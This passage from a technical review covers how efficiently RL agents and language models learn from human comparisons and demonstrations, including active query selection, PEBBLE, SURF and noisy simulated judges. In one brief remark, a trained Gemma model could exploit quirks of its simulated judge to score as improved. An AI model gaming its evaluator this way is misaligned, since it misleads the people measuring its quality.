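Macuglia, Friedrich and Ramponi (2025), in *Fine-tuning Behavioral Cloning Policies with Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, worked out how much demonstrations can save. Their algorithm considers only policies close to the imitated one and uses comparisons to choose among them. They measure regret, the total amount by which the policies tried during $T$ rounds of comparison fall short of the best policy. With $n$ demonstrations, and leaving out constants and some logarithmic factors, regret is at most about

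$$\sqrt{T}\,\sqrt{\log\left(1 + \frac{T}{n}\right)} + \frac{\sqrt{T}}{\sqrt{n\,\gamma_{\min}}}$$

where $\gamma_{\min}$ is the probability of the rarest situation and action that occur in the expert's behaviour. For a fixed $T$, both terms shrink towards zero as $n$ grows. Once $n$ is much larger than $T$, halving the bound takes about four times as many demonstrations. The proof assumes, however, that the demonstrator already follows the best policy, which the Enduro expert certainly did not.

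The automatic labels of 2018 compared the expert only with the agent's first attempts. *Learning from Preferences and Mixed Demonstrations in General Settings* (Brown, Ek and Mullins, 2025) introduced LEOPARD, a method that ranks demonstrations above the agent's behaviour throughout training and learns from comparisons at the same time. In four simulated tasks, it beat the usual sequence of learning a reward from demonstrations and then adjusting it with comparisons. On a running robot called Half Cheetah, it scored 5,650, against 1,540 for the best version of that sequence. In two of the four tasks, however, demonstrations alone scored higher than a half-and-half mix of demonstrations and comparisons. LEOPARD's ranking also produces false labels if the agent overtakes the demonstrator.

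The same method works with text. *Aligning Language Models with Demonstrated Feedback* (2024) treats a few expert-written answers as better than anything the model writes, so every answer the model writes provides another comparison. Developers of chat models usually start more simply, by training the model to imitate written answers before they collect any comparisons.

Baur, Metz and colleagues (2026), in *MAVRL*, fitted one reward model to demonstrations, comparisons, ratings and emergency stops together. They also compared mixtures with single kinds of feedback while holding the total number of pieces fixed, so that mixtures could not win simply by using more. In a lunar landing task with 256 pieces, comparisons alone scored 47.5 and demonstrations alone 115.7, where 100 is the score of a policy trained on the true reward. No mixture beat demonstrations alone. Counting this way favours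 demonstrations, because a complete landing counts the same as one click. Baur and colleagues also corrupted each kind of feedback in turn and fitted the reward model as if nothing had changed. In two grid worlds, the full mixture kept at least 90 per cent of its performance when the comparisons, ratings or stops were bad, but only 38 to 50 per cent when the demonstrations were. When a reward model is fitted as if a poor demonstrator were an expert, it is hard to correct with other feedback.

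### Tasks that people cannot perform

Programs gave the feedback in most of these later experiments, and they can demonstrate a task as well as their designers like, which people often can't do. Bıyık and colleagues asked 15 people to teach a real robot arm to reach a target, once with five demonstrations and once with one demonstration and 15 comparisons. Many struggled to steer the arm. With demonstrations alone, the robot often didn't even reach for the target. Participants preferred the robot that had also learned from comparisons, although they didn't find it easier to train, partly because each comparison took about 45 seconds to generate.

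A clumsy demonstration can still be useful if the agent can work out what the person was attempting. Brown, Goo and Niekum trained a policy to imitate a weak demonstrator, added more and more random noise to its actions, and assumed that the noisier versions were worse. They trained a reward model on the resulting rankings so that it learned what counted as improvement, and the agent could then significantly outperform the demonstrator without any human comparisons. The method needs a demonstrator who is better than random. *Imitating the Imperfect* (2026) also points out that in more complex tasks, extra noise may not make behaviour steadily worse.

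For some tasks there is no demonstration to start from. Nobody could have steered the one-legged robot of 2017 through a backflip by hand, but it learned to do one from 900 comparisons, presumably because its early movements included some partial rotations for a judge to prefer. If an agent's first attempts include no partial success, as in Montezuma's Revenge, and nobody can demonstrate the task, comparing more of those attempts will not help.

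## Choosing which comparisons to ask for

Comparing two clips in which an agent does nothing useful wastes a judge's time, and so does asking a question whose answer the reward model can already predict. A comparison conveys a full bit only if both answers are equally likely beforehand. If the reward model correctly gives one clip a 99% chance of being preferred, the answer conveys 0.08 bits on average, and a judge would have to answer about twelve such questions to convey one bit.

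Random pairs can also contain two answers that mean the same thing. In an example from Asghari and colleagues, a language model has to decide whether a remark about drinking water is positive or negative. The reward model learns nothing about the remark from a person's choice between the answers "Positive." and "Positive sentiment.", but it does learn something from a choice between "positive" and "Neutral".

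In active querying, software searches many candidate pairs and shows people only those whose answers should improve the reward model most. It is difficult to estimate how much an answer will help before anyone has given it.

### Three ways to score a candidate pair

The three main selection rules all start from a set of $K$ reward functions that fit the answers collected so far. With neural networks, these are usually several separately trained predictors, called an ensemble. Predictor $k$ gives a chance $P_k$ that the judge will prefer clip 1, and $\bar P$ is the average of these chances. Two of the rules can then be written as

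$$\text{disagreement} = \frac{1}{K}\sum_k (P_k - \bar P)^2$$

$$\text{information gain} = H(\bar P) - \frac{1}{K}\sum_k H(P_k)$$

where $H(p) = -p\log_2 p - (1-p)\log_2(1-p)$ is the uncertainty, in bits, about a choice with probability $p$. Disagreement is simply the variance of the predictions. Information gain takes the total uncertainty about the answer and subtracts the part that would remain even if the true reward function were known, because the judge finds the pair a close call.

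The third rule, volume removal, comes from robotics. Sadigh, Dragan and colleagues (2017), in *Active Preference-Based Learning of Reward Functions*, treated all the possible reward functions as a region of space. Each answer makes some of them less plausible and so removes part of the region. Their software constructed the pair of clips whose answer should remove the most:

$$\text{volume removed} = 1 - \bar P^2 - (1 - \bar P)^2$$

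One method that chooses which comparisons to ask for has a proven limit on how many it needs to converge. In a driving simulation, it learned faster than methods that did not choose their comparisons.

Suppose three predictors give the following chances that a judge will prefer clip 1:

| Pair | Predicted chances | Disagreement | Volume removed | Information gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9, 0.9, 0.9 | 0 | 0.18 | 0 bits |
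| B | 0.9, 0.5, 0.1 | 0.107 | 0.50 | 0.35 bits |
| C | 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 | 0 | 0.50 | 0 bits |

The three predictors agree on pair A but disagree on pair B. If the judge picks clip 1 in pair B, Bayes' rule changes the predictors' weights from a third each to 60%, 33% and 7%. Picking clip 1 in pair A leaves the weights unchanged, because all three predictors gave that choice the same probability.

The predictors agree that the judge is equally likely to choose either clip in pair C, so the answer can't tell the predictors apart. Volume removal still scores this pair as highly as pair B. Bıyık, Palan and colleagues (2019) proved in *Asking Easy Questions* that a pair of identical clips always gets the highest possible score under this rule. They argue that volume removal works in practice only because the search for the best pair tends to settle on some other pair first. Even then, the questions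 can be very hard to answer. For a robot learning how fast to move, between 0 and 10 metres per second, asking whether 4.9 or 5.1 is better would halve the range, but nobody could see the difference.

Information gain avoids such questions. In four simulated robot tasks, Bıyık and colleagues found that it learned faster than volume removal, and that simulated judges made slightly fewer mistakes on its questions than on random ones. They then asked 15 people to judge clips from two simulations and 12 people to judge a real robot. Each person answered 15 questions chosen by each rule and found the information-gain questions easier.

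The same formula also gives a rule for when to stop asking. The robot should stop once no remaining pair has an expected information gain above its threshold, which is the number of bits that would justify asking the question. This determines how much feedback is enough, provided that someone can set the thresholds and the robot's estimate of its own uncertainty is right. The second condition is realistic for these robots, whose reward is a weighted sum of a few known features, but it is much harder to meet with a neural network.

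### From ranking problems to neural networks

Choosing comparisons carefully also works well when the only task is to rank a fixed list. *Maximizing the efficiency of human feedback in AI alignment* (Chouliaras and Chatzopoulos, 2025) compared several strategies on 100 simulated items with hidden scores. The best was modelled on a Swiss chess tournament and, after each round, paired items whose next result was hard to predict. It used fewer than 2,500 comparisons on average, while the usual method of fitting a Bradley–Terry model to random pairs needed more than 17,500 to outperform it.

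That test is unusually favourable to selecting comparisons. A hundred items form only 4,950 pairs, so 17,500 random comparisons cover each pair three or four times on average. A reward model for games or text has to score behaviour that nobody has compared, and it can learn something about such behaviour from almost any pair.

Results with neural networks were less encouraging from the start. Christiano and colleagues chose clips by disagreement among three predictors, which helped on some tasks and hurt on others, even though they had ten candidate pairs for every one they showed. They called their rule a crude approximation and said that ideally they would estimate the expected value of the information in each answer. A year later, Ibarz and colleagues went back to choosing clips at random, partly because the ensemble had slowed updates to the reward model.

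Poor uncertainty estimates are one likely reason. A variance computed from three numbers is very noisy, and three networks trained on overlapping samples of the same labels can make the same mistake without disagreeing. The problem persists in larger models. *Deep Bayesian Active Learning for Preference Modeling in Large Language Models* (2024) identifies biased uncertainty estimates as an obstacle to active querying, particularly in language models.

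The selected clips may also be harder for people to judge. Predictors tend to disagree most about situations unlike those in the training data, and in a game these may be moments that are confusing to watch in a two-second clip. But the simulated judge in the tests by Christiano and colleagues never made mistakes, so confused judges can't explain why selection hurt there.

### Disagreement about the reward or about what to do

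Even an accurate measure of disagreement may lead to useless comparisons. Predictors may disagree about which of two hopeless attempts is worse, and knowing the answer doesn't help an agent that should avoid both.

Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *OPRIDE*, tried to ask only about differences that affect the best policy. Their agents learned from recorded behaviour, with a budget of ten comparisons per task. The researchers trained several reward functions and, from each one, a value function $V$, which estimates how much reward an agent can collect in the long run. They then chose the clips $\tau_1$ and $\tau_2$ that maximised

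$$\Big| \big(V_i(\tau_1) - V_j(\tau_1)\big) - \big(V_i(\tau_2) - V_j(\tau_2)\big) \Big|$$

This is large when value function $i$ favours one clip much more strongly than value function $j$ does. In a test on simulated robot-arm tasks, they kept the rest of the method fixed and changed only how it chose the ten comparisons:

| Task | Random pairs | Disagreement about reward | Disagreement about value |
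|---|---|---|---|
| Picking from a bin | 71.9 | 78.5 | 93.3 |
| Pressing a button past a wall | 77.2 | 67.4 | 77.7 |
| Closing a door | 72.3 | 88.3 | 94.8 |
| Closing a tap | 59.4 | 48.7 | 73.1 |
| Inserting a peg | 13.8 | 9.7 | 79.0 |
| Reaching | 83.3 | 86.6 | 88.0 |
| Sweeping | 28.7 | 18.2 | 78.5 |
| Average | 58.1 | 56.8 | 83.5 |

Choosing pairs by disagreement about the reward worked better than choosing them at random in three tasks and worse in four, a result as mixed as the one in 2017. Choosing them by disagreement about value worked best in all seven, but about two thirds of its total advantage over random choice came from two tasks, inserting a peg and sweeping.

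Ten comparisons is very few, but part of the agents' performance comes from the recordings. Yang and colleagues also trained agents with a reward of zero everywhere. On a pushing task, these agents scored 57.5 and the full method with ten comparisons scored 59.1, so the comparisons added almost nothing. In sweeping, agents with zero reward scored 29.0, about the same as agents with ten random comparisons, but choosing the comparisons well raised the score to 78.5.

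Some algorithms encourage the policy to try answers whose reward is uncertain relative to a baseline, then ask a judge to compare two answers from that policy. *Towards Efficient Online Exploration for Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (Li and Yan, 2025) shows theoretically that this approach can fail badly. Suppose there is one good answer and two equally poor ones, and the baseline is the good answer. The policy may keep producing the two poor answers because nobody knows how they compare with the baseline. The judge then compares the poor answers with each other, which does not reduce that uncertainty.

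They proved that, with a probability of at least 16%, one such algorithm remains well short of the best policy for up to

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\, e^{\,r_{\max}/\beta}$$

rounds, where $r_{\max}$ is the largest possible reward and $\beta$ is the strength of the penalty for moving away from the starting policy. With $r_{\max} = 1$ and $\beta = 0.1$, that is about 11,000 comparisons to choose among three answers. Li and Yan propose comparing an answer from the current policy with one from the previous policy instead. They proved that this avoids the exponential delay when there is a fixed list of possible answers and no prompts.

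### Choosing between a language model's answers

A language model can write many answers to the same prompt, so software has plenty of pairs to choose from. Dwaracherla, Asghari and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Exploration for LLMs*, had Google's small model Gemini Nano write 100 answers to each prompt. The software picked two of them for a simulated judge built on the larger Gemini Pro. They compared four ways of picking:

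- Passive exploration takes two answers at random.
- Boltzmann exploration favours answers to which the reward model gives high scores, and ignores uncertainty.
- Infomax takes the pair on which an ensemble of ten predictors disagrees most.
- Double Thompson sampling draws one predictor at random and takes its favourite answer, then draws again until it gets a different favourite.

Double Thompson sampling did best, needing about a tenth as many comparisons to match what passive exploration achieved with 30,000. Infomax did very well at first but later fell far behind, perhaps because it kept selecting answers for comparison that earlier feedback had shown to be poor. Double Thompson sampling normally selects only answers that at least one predictor ranks first.

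The language model stayed fixed throughout this experiment. To measure performance, Dwaracherla and colleagues sampled another 100 answers to each prompt from it and took the one with the highest predicted reward. The tenfold saving therefore applies to learning to pick among the language model's answers, not to training the language model.

Muldrew, Hayes and colleagues (2024), in *Active Preference Learning for Large Language Models*, did train the language model. They used direct preference optimization (DPO), which adjusts the model directly from comparisons without a separate reward model. In place of a learned score, DPO has an implicit reward for answer $y$ to prompt $x$,

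$$\hat r(x, y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_0(y \mid x)}$$

which measures how much more likely the answer has become since the start of training. Their software first picked prompts where the model was most uncertain what to write, then the pairs with the largest gap in implicit reward.

Picking large gaps, nearly the opposite of looking for close calls, aims to find pairs where the model strongly prefers the wrong response, because those labels produce the biggest updates. If the strong preference is right, the label changes the model little, so the rule should work best early in training, when the model is often wrong. With GPT-4 as the judge and models of about a billion parameters, this rule raised the share of comparisons the trained model won by 1 to 6% on average.

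Asghari and colleagues say that earlier work on active querying for language models achieved gains of 2 to 5 times, on a narrower range of prompts than they used. Dwaracherla and colleagues' tenfold figure is above those gains, and later tests of the DPO method found much smaller ones.

Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Random Is Hard to Beat*, tested this two-step rule on newer models with 1.7 to 7 billion parameters, using several reward models and members of the GPT-5 family as judges. The rule barely changed win rates compared with random pairs, and each round of choosing and training took about 20 times as long. They suggest that a modern model's own answers are already informative enough for random pairs to work well.

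The rule did help the weakest model, Gemma-2B, keep its general abilities when it was trained to be harmless. Some runs with random pairs badly damaged those abilities. With one of the judges, random pairs lowered the model's average score on standard benchmarks by 9.55 points, with a standard deviation of 15.90 between runs. With chosen pairs, the average hardly changed and the runs varied much less. But choosing pairs didn't reduce the number of labels needed to reach a given win rate.

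Oh and colleagues tested only one selection rule, and with DPO they had no ensemble for measuring disagreement. *Deep Bayesian Active Learning for Preference Modeling in Large Language Models* combines uncertainty with a preference for prompts unlike those already labelled. This should help when people label large batches at once, since a rule based on uncertainty alone could fill a batch with near-duplicates.

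### Efficient exploration with Gemma

The largest claimed saving comes from Asghari and colleagues, who trained a Gemma language model with about nine billion parameters. Their reward model is a copy of Gemma with a small network, called a head, that turns the model's internal representation of an answer into a score. They added 100 more heads to measure uncertainty. Each of these combines a fixed random network with one that learns from the labels. The random networks keep the heads different, so they should still disagree about answers for which there is little evidence. Together, the heads increase the number of parameters by well under 5%.

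Training repeats the following cycle:

1. Gemma writes sixteen answers to each of 64 prompts.
2. For each of the 120 possible pairs of answers to a prompt, the 100 heads predict the judge's choice, and the software picks the pair whose predictions vary most.
3. A simulated judge chooses the better answer in each of the 64 selected pairs.
4. The reward model and its extra heads learn from these choices.
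5. Gemma learns from the reward model's scores for its answers, and the next cycle begins with the updated Gemma.

Step 2 is the infomax rule, which performed worse than double Thompson sampling in 2024. It does better here, possibly because Gemma improves during training, so there are fewer poor answers to ask about.

The cycle depends on a change to the last step. For answers $Y$ and $Y'$ to the same prompt, the training signal for $Y$ is

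$$p(Y \succeq Y') - \tfrac{1}{2} + \epsilon$$

where $p$ is the predicted chance that the judge prefers $Y$ and $\epsilon$ is a small positive number, the "affirmative nudge". A positive signal makes the answer more likely, and a negative one makes it less likely. Suppose the better answer has a 70% chance of winning. Without the nudge, the two signals are +0.2 and −0.2. With an illustrative nudge of 0.05, they become +0.25 and −0.15.

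Without the nudge, performance rose for a while and then collapsed. Stopping before the collapse or lowering the learning rate also avoided it, but gave worse results. The paper doesn't explain in detail why the nudge works. One possibility is that making an answer less likely shifts probability to other text, which may be worse, and the nudge counteracts this by slightly favouring what Gemma already writes.

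### How much of the gain comes from selection?

Asghari and colleagues compared four algorithms, each of which they tuned separately:

| Algorithm | Who writes the answers for the judge | How the pair is chosen |
|---|---|---|
| Offline | The starting model, throughout | At random |
| Periodic | A model retrained from the start after every 25,600 choices | At random |
| Online | A model updated after every 64 choices | At random from sixteen answers |
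| Information-directed | A model updated after every 64 choices | Most varied predictions among sixteen answers |

The information-directed algorithm needed fewer than 20,000 choices to match the offline algorithm's results with 200,000. Only part of this more than tenfold saving came from choosing better questions. Both online algorithms did much better than offline training, and selection added a further large gain, but the researchers reported a figure only for the combined saving.

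Comparing online with information-directed training isolates the effect of pair selection fairly well, because both algorithms draw pairs from sixteen answers and train Gemma in much the same way. The information-directed algorithm also has a more complex head for its main reward estimate, but such a head didn't improve the other algorithms.

Online training differs from offline training in more than the source of the answers. It adds the nudge and trains Gemma partly on the answers with the highest and lowest predicted rewards. For every 64 choices by the judge, it trains Gemma on 512 ordered pairs of answers, compared with 128 in offline training. Some of the saving in labels may therefore come from more computation per label.

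Fresh answers do have an advantage, because as Gemma improves, offline labels increasingly describe answers it no longer writes. The Pong agents whose labels all came from the start of training had the same problem. Periodic retraining reduces the problem, and shorter periods work better, but each period requires training new models from scratch. Updating the same models continuously avoids starting over.

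A separate reward model also seems to matter. When the researchers updated Gemma directly from the choices, as DPO does, it did somewhat better than with offline training but wasn't competitive with their online algorithm. This may help explain why Oh and colleagues saw so little benefit from selection. They used a method without a separate reward model and a rule that favoured confident predictions, so their negative result doesn't contradict the gain from choosing pairs on which 100 heads disagree.

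### The simulated judge

The judge was a reward model built on Gemini 1.5 Pro, which is much larger than Gemma. Asghari and colleagues intended the difference in size to imitate the complexity of human preferences. But the judge's answers follow the Bradley–Terry formula, which the reward model being trained also uses to learn from them. People don't follow that formula exactly, so a selection rule that relies on it could be less effective with human judges.

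The same judge also evaluated the finished models, on a thousand new prompts. If training taught Gemma to exploit a quirk of the judge, doing so would count as an improvement. This applies to all four algorithms, but the most efficient algorithm may also pick up such exploits fastest. A test with people as judges would show whether the tenfold saving carries over to human preferences.

People would also have to label each batch before the model could choose the next. Collecting 20,000 choices in batches of 64 would take about 310 rounds. That would be manageable if many people could answer within a minute, but much slower with experts who need hours for each judgement.

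### From a tenfold to a thousandfold gain

Asghari and colleagues also project that a million choices with their algorithm would match a billion with offline training. To get this figure, they fitted a curve to the win rate of each algorithm against the starting model:

$$w(n) = 1 - 0.5\left(\frac{n}{a}\right)^{-b}$$

Here $n$ is the number of choices. At $n = a$ the trained model wins half the time, so it is no better than the starting model, and $b$ determines how quickly its remaining losses shrink. Setting the two curves equal gives the number of offline choices that would match $n$ choices with the new algorithm:

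$$n_{\text{offline}} = a_{\text{offline}} \left(\frac{n}{a_{\text{new}}}\right)^{b_{\text{new}}/b_{\text{offline}}}$$

If 20,000 choices match 200,000 and a million match a billion, the ratio of the two exponents must be about 2.2. The projection is very sensitive to that ratio. With the same tenfold gain at 20,000 choices, a ratio of 1.8 would give about a 230-fold gain at a million choices instead of a 1,000-fold gain.

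The experiments had only 200,000 training prompts, with one choice for each. A million choices is five times that number, and a billion offline choices is 5,000 times, so the data provide little evidence about whether either curve keeps its shape at those scales.

There are also reasons to expect the curves to flatten. The formula approaches a win rate of 100%, but the win rate in these experiments is the average probability that the judge prefers the new answer. Under the Bradley–Terry model, a 99% probability requires the new answer to lead by 4.6 points in the judge's score, and 100% requires an infinite lead. If the starting model already answers a simple question correctly, the judge may not prefer any other answer that strongly. In the 2024 experiment by Dwaracherla and colleagues, all the curves appeared to level off, which the researchers attributed to the limited capacity of their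 reward models. If offline training levelled off below the win rate that the new algorithm reaches with a million choices, no number of offline choices would match it, so the gain could not be expressed as a multiple.

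## Unsupervised pretraining and reuse of experience in simulated robots

An untrained robot provides few pairs of clips worth comparing, however good the rule for selecting them. It moves at random, so its clips look much alike and are hard to judge. Ibarz and colleagues had dealt with this by starting from demonstrations, which are often hard to obtain for robots. *PEBBLE* (Lee, Smith and Abbeel, 2021) instead let the agent explore by itself before anyone judged it, and reused all its past experience by recomputing the rewards each time the reward model changed. Researchers who train simulated robots from comparisons still build on PEBBLE or test new methods against it.

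### Explore, compare, relabel

PEBBLE works as follows:

1. The agent explores for 10,000 steps without feedback, and the software stores everything it does.
2. A judge compares pairs of clips from the stored behaviour.
3. The reward model trains on the comparisons collected so far.
4. The software recalculates the reward of every stored step with the updated reward model.
5. The policy learns from the stored steps while adding new ones, and after a fixed number of steps the cycle returns to step 2.

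During exploration, training pushes the agent to maximise the entropy of the states it visits,

$$\mathcal{H}(s) = -\mathbb{E}_{s \sim p(s)}\big[\log p(s)\big]$$

where $p(s)$ is how densely its visits cover state $s$. Entropy is high when the visits are spread widely. Nobody can calculate $p$ exactly for a robot with many joints, so the software estimates it from distances. If the $k$-th nearest stored state lies at distance $d$ in a space with $q$ dimensions, the density there is roughly proportional to $1/d^q$, and $-\log p$ therefore grows with $\log d$. Leaving out constants, this gives a reward for each step:

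$$r^{\text{int}}(s_t) = \log \lVert s_t - s_t^{k} \rVert$$

where $s_t^{k}$ is that neighbour. A state ten times as far from its neighbour earns 2.3 more reward. The formula has nothing to do with the task, so a new way of falling over can earn as much as a new way of standing up. But the resulting clips differ visibly, which gives a judge something to prefer.

Step 4, relabelling, lets PEBBLE reuse old experience even though its reward model keeps changing. Christiano and colleagues had used on-policy algorithms, which learn from the policy's latest behaviour and then discard it. Such algorithms work well with a changing reward model but need a great deal of fresh experience. PEBBLE uses soft actor-critic (SAC), an off-policy algorithm that learns from stored experience repeatedly, but the stored rewards come from older reward models. If an early model gave a lurch forward a reward of 0.8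 and later comparisons reduced this to 0.1, the policy would go on learning from the 0.8 without relabelling. Relabelling replaces the old reward with the new one, so a comparison made late in training also corrects what the policy learns from its earliest steps, without taking any more human time.

### What PEBBLE saved

Lee and colleagues reimplemented the 2017 method with PPO, a newer on-policy algorithm, and used a simulated judge that never made mistakes. Three tasks came from the DeepMind Control Suite, a collection of simulated bodies: a running cheetah, a two-legged walker and a walking quadruped. With 1,400 comparisons, PEBBLE did as well as SAC trained on the true reward. The 2017 method fell short of PPO trained on the true reward, even with up to 2,100 comparisons. Christiano and colleagues needed only 700 comparisons per robot task, but their tasks were different, so the reimplementation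 is the better baseline for PEBBLE.

The other six tasks came from Meta-World, a set of 50 tasks for a simulated robot arm. PEBBLE matched SAC on all six and beat the 2017 method, even when that method had more feedback. But the tasks took many comparisons, from 2,500 to 10,000 for four of them, such as opening a window, and 25,000 or 50,000 for opening a drawer and for sweeping. Fifty thousand comparisons is about nine times as many as for an Atari game, and would take a person 42 to 69 hours at the 3 to 5 seconds per comparison that contractors took in 2017.

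Lee and colleagues trained the quadruped with 1,400 comparisons, adding relabelling first and then exploration to measure the effect of each. Relabelling improved performance significantly, and exploration made learning faster and the final result better. Exploration also helped the 2017 method on the quadruped and the walker, so its benefit doesn't depend on relabelling.

The benefit of exploration seems to depend on the task. Hejna and Sadigh (2022), in *Few-Shot Preference Learning for Human-in-the-Loop RL*, found that exploration offered no large improvement on Meta-World. They suggest that a walking robot can quickly cover much of what its body can do, whereas an arm has to reach an object and then interact with it. A judge can't give feedback on how the arm moves a block until the arm has learned to grasp one. This difficulty, which Montezuma's Revenge also posed on Atari, probably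 explains part of the gap between 1,400 comparisons and 50,000.

The researchers themselves also taught the robots behaviours that the benchmarks don't define. They used 50 comparisons to make a cart swing a pole, 50 to make a one-legged robot do a backflip, and 200 to make the quadruped wave a front leg. They used another 200 to teach the walker to use both legs, after an agent trained on the benchmark's reward had earned top scores by walking on one. No behaviour took more than an hour of human time. The 2017 backflip took 900 comparisons, 18 times as many as the later one, but the learning algorithm had also changed and nobody scored the two backflips on a common scale.

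### Learning from clips nobody has judged

PEBBLE stores far more behaviour than human judges compare. *SURF* (Park, Seo and colleagues, 2022) uses the reward model to label some of the unjudged pairs of clips. When the model gives one clip more than a 99% chance of being preferred, or 99.9% on some tasks, SURF treats that prediction as a judge's label. The threshold has to be strict because training on a wrong prediction reinforces the mistake, and a threshold of 95% gave worse results on the walker.

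SURF also gets more out of the real labels by cutting each 60-step clip to a random stretch of 45 to 55 steps and keeping the judge's answer. This assumes that the judge would have given the same answer for a slightly shorter or shifted clip. The two techniques each helped alone and worked best together. The gains on the walker were largest with only 50 or 100 comparisons.

With 400 comparisons, SURF opened the window almost every time, while PEBBLE succeeded about half the time. Park and colleagues also point out that PEBBLE had needed 2,500 comparisons to match SAC on this task, about six times as many. That ratio is weaker evidence that SURF saves human time than the result at equal budgets. The 2,500 comparisons were the smallest budget that Lee and colleagues listed for the task, so PEBBLE might have managed with fewer. The clips in the original PEBBLE experiment were also shorter, at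 ten steps each, so a judge would have watched 50,000 steps of behaviour there and 48,000 with SURF.

The method also worked from camera images on the walker, where training with 200 comparisons did about as well as training with the true reward. Semi-supervised learning had saved few labels on Atari in 2018, but that didn't rule out the general idea.

### Borrowing a reward model from earlier tasks

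Hejna and Sadigh replaced exploration with a different kind of pretraining. They trained a reward model on earlier tasks so that it could adapt to a new one after a few comparisons. The training method, model-agnostic meta-learning, looks for starting weights $\psi$ that minimise

$$\sum_i \mathcal{L}\big(\psi - \alpha \nabla_\psi \mathcal{L}(\psi, \mathcal{D}_i),\ \mathcal{D}_i\big)$$

where $\mathcal{D}_i$ holds the comparisons for earlier task $i$, $\mathcal{L}$ is the usual comparison loss, and $\alpha$ is the size of an update. The inner expression is the set of weights after one update on task $i$. The starting weights therefore don't have to be good at any task, as long as a small update makes them good. On a new task, the software returns to these weights after each round of feedback and adapts them again using all the comparisons collected so far.

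They pretrained on ten Meta-World tasks and tested on six others. Three of the six had also appeared in the PEBBLE experiments:

| New task | Largest budget for PEBBLE | Budget after pretraining on other tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Pressing a button | 10,000 | 500 |
| Opening a drawer | 50,000 | 1,000 |
| Sweeping | 50,000 | 2,500 |

Hejna and Sadigh estimate that their method reduces the feedback needed by a factor of 20. Their agents eventually matched SAC trained on the true reward on five of the six new tasks, all except button pressing. PEBBLE learned nothing useful from the smaller feedback budgets. Halving the feedback again made almost no difference in three tasks.

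The saving depends on having earlier tasks with known rewards. Each of the ten tasks had 25 variations, and the true reward function labelled 6,000 comparisons for each variation, or 1.5 million in all. People would need 1,250 to 2,080 hours to label that many. The recordings came mostly from scripted policies that could already do the earlier tasks. Hejna and Sadigh note that recordings of good policies could replace known rewards, but someone would still have to produce those policies. Their method is therefore most useful to a laboratory that has already solved many similar tasks.

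The new task must also resemble the old ones. In a running test, the reward model was pretrained on ten target speeds between 0.25 and 2.75 metres per second and then learned a target of 1.5 from about 100 comparisons. PEBBLE did much worse even with 1,000. But 1.5 is in the middle of the pretraining range, and Hejna and Sadigh expect that a reward model trained from scratch would do better on a very different task. On a real robot arm, policies trained in simulation with 200 simulated comparisons stopped an average of 6.1 and 5.6 centimetres from two new targets, compared with 10.5 and 12.9 for PEBBLE. None of these averages was within the 2.5 centimetres that the researchers had defined as success.

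This is a small-scale version of the reduction in human feedback that Leike and colleagues hoped for in 2018, except that researchers had to supply labels to train the reward model on concepts such as a closed window or a target speed.

### Judges that err, skip and forget

Nearly all of these figures come from perfect simulated judges. The PEBBLE researchers and Anca Dragan set out to test less ideal judges. Lee, Smith and colleagues (2021), in *B-Pref*, compared the perfect judge with five others:

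- A noisy judge chooses according to the Bradley–Terry formula, so close calls can go either way.
- A careless judge gives the wrong answer 10% of the time.
- A skipping judge declines to compare two poor clips.
- A tying judge calls a tie when the rewards are close.
- A short-sighted judge counts each step only 90% as much as the next. In a 50-step clip, the first step has 0.6% of the weight of the last.

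In tests on the walker, the quadruped, button pressing and sweeping, PEBBLE and the 2017 method both explored first and used the same rule for choosing comparisons. The main remaining difference was that PEBBLE used SAC with relabelling, while the 2017 method used PPO. PEBBLE still did better in most of the tests, especially on the arm tasks, but both methods often did badly with the noisy and careless judges.

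Surprisingly, judges that skipped some comparisons or declared ties were more useful on the quadruped than the perfect judge. The perfect judge picks a winner even when the difference is trivial. Skips and ties avoid exaggerating such differences, which may be why they helped.

Lee and colleagues also tried to protect the reward model from mistakes by softening every label, so that a win counted as 95% instead of 100%. This hardly helped, but we can infer little from that about the 2017 correction for random answers. When a label strongly contradicts the model, the 2017 correction almost cancels the label's effect, whereas softening reduces the slope of the loss only from about 1 to 0.95.

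### How much carries over to people?

Errors at random raise the number of labels needed even for an ideal learner. A judge with error rate $\epsilon$ conveys at most $1 - H(\epsilon)$ bits per comparison, where $H$ is the uncertainty formula used for choosing comparisons. *Evaluating Feature Dependent Noise in Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives PEBBLE's scores on two Meta-World tasks as uniformly random errors increase:

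| Error rate | Most information per label | Labels needed, relative to a perfect judge | Sweeping score | Hammering score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.53 bits | 1.9 times | 850 | 2,478 |
| 20% | 0.28 bits | 3.6 times | 217 | 1,608 |
| 30% | 0.12 bits | 8.4 times | 115 | 437 |
| 40% | 0.03 bits | 34 times | 37 | 468 |

Scores in both tasks still fell steeply, although the sweeping scores varied so much between runs that the standard deviation at 10% was larger than the average. The Atari judges of 2018 made errors 5 to 10% of the time, which would reduce a sixfold or twentyfold saving but not eliminate it.

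Some people make many more errors. Hejna and Sadigh had four people train a simulated arm to reach a target, with 48 comparisons each. The results were good unless a person's agreement with the true reward fell below 75%. In harder tasks that used pretraining on other tasks, one experienced user made 64 comparisons to teach an arm to close a window and 100 to teach it to close a door. PEBBLE failed completely on the window but made some progress on the door, which an arm can shut by slamming into it.

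These trials also showed that the selection rule can cause errors, because pairs on which the reward models disagreed often looked identical to people. Hejna and Sadigh therefore let people skip pairs and chose half of the Meta-World comparisons at random. Pretraining also made the comparisons easier to judge. Late in training, the pretrained agent's clips might show a closed window and an open one, while PEBBLE's showed two slightly different arm positions.

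Disagreement with the true reward isn't always a mistake, however. *Preference Transformer* (2023) reports that people often disagreed with simulated judges, partly because people considered which way a robot was heading in a maze and the simulated judge didn't. Some methods did better with simulated labels than with human ones on easy walking tasks, but *Direct Preference-based Policy Optimization without Reward Modeling* (2023) reports that one method did much worse with simulated labels. A simulated judge can therefore make a method look better or worse than it would with people.

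The most direct recent comparison suggests that replacing simulated labels with human ones can lower the average score only slightly. *Video-Based Optimal Transport for Feedback-Efficient Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tested one method with both kinds of label on seven datasets of recorded robot behaviour. The average score was 78.6 with simulated labels and 75.5 with human ones, but on one walking dataset the score fell from 108.1 to 90.8. In PEBBLE, a bad early label can also change which behaviour the agent produces next, a problem that agents avoid when they learn from recordings.

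### Budgets in 2025 and 2026

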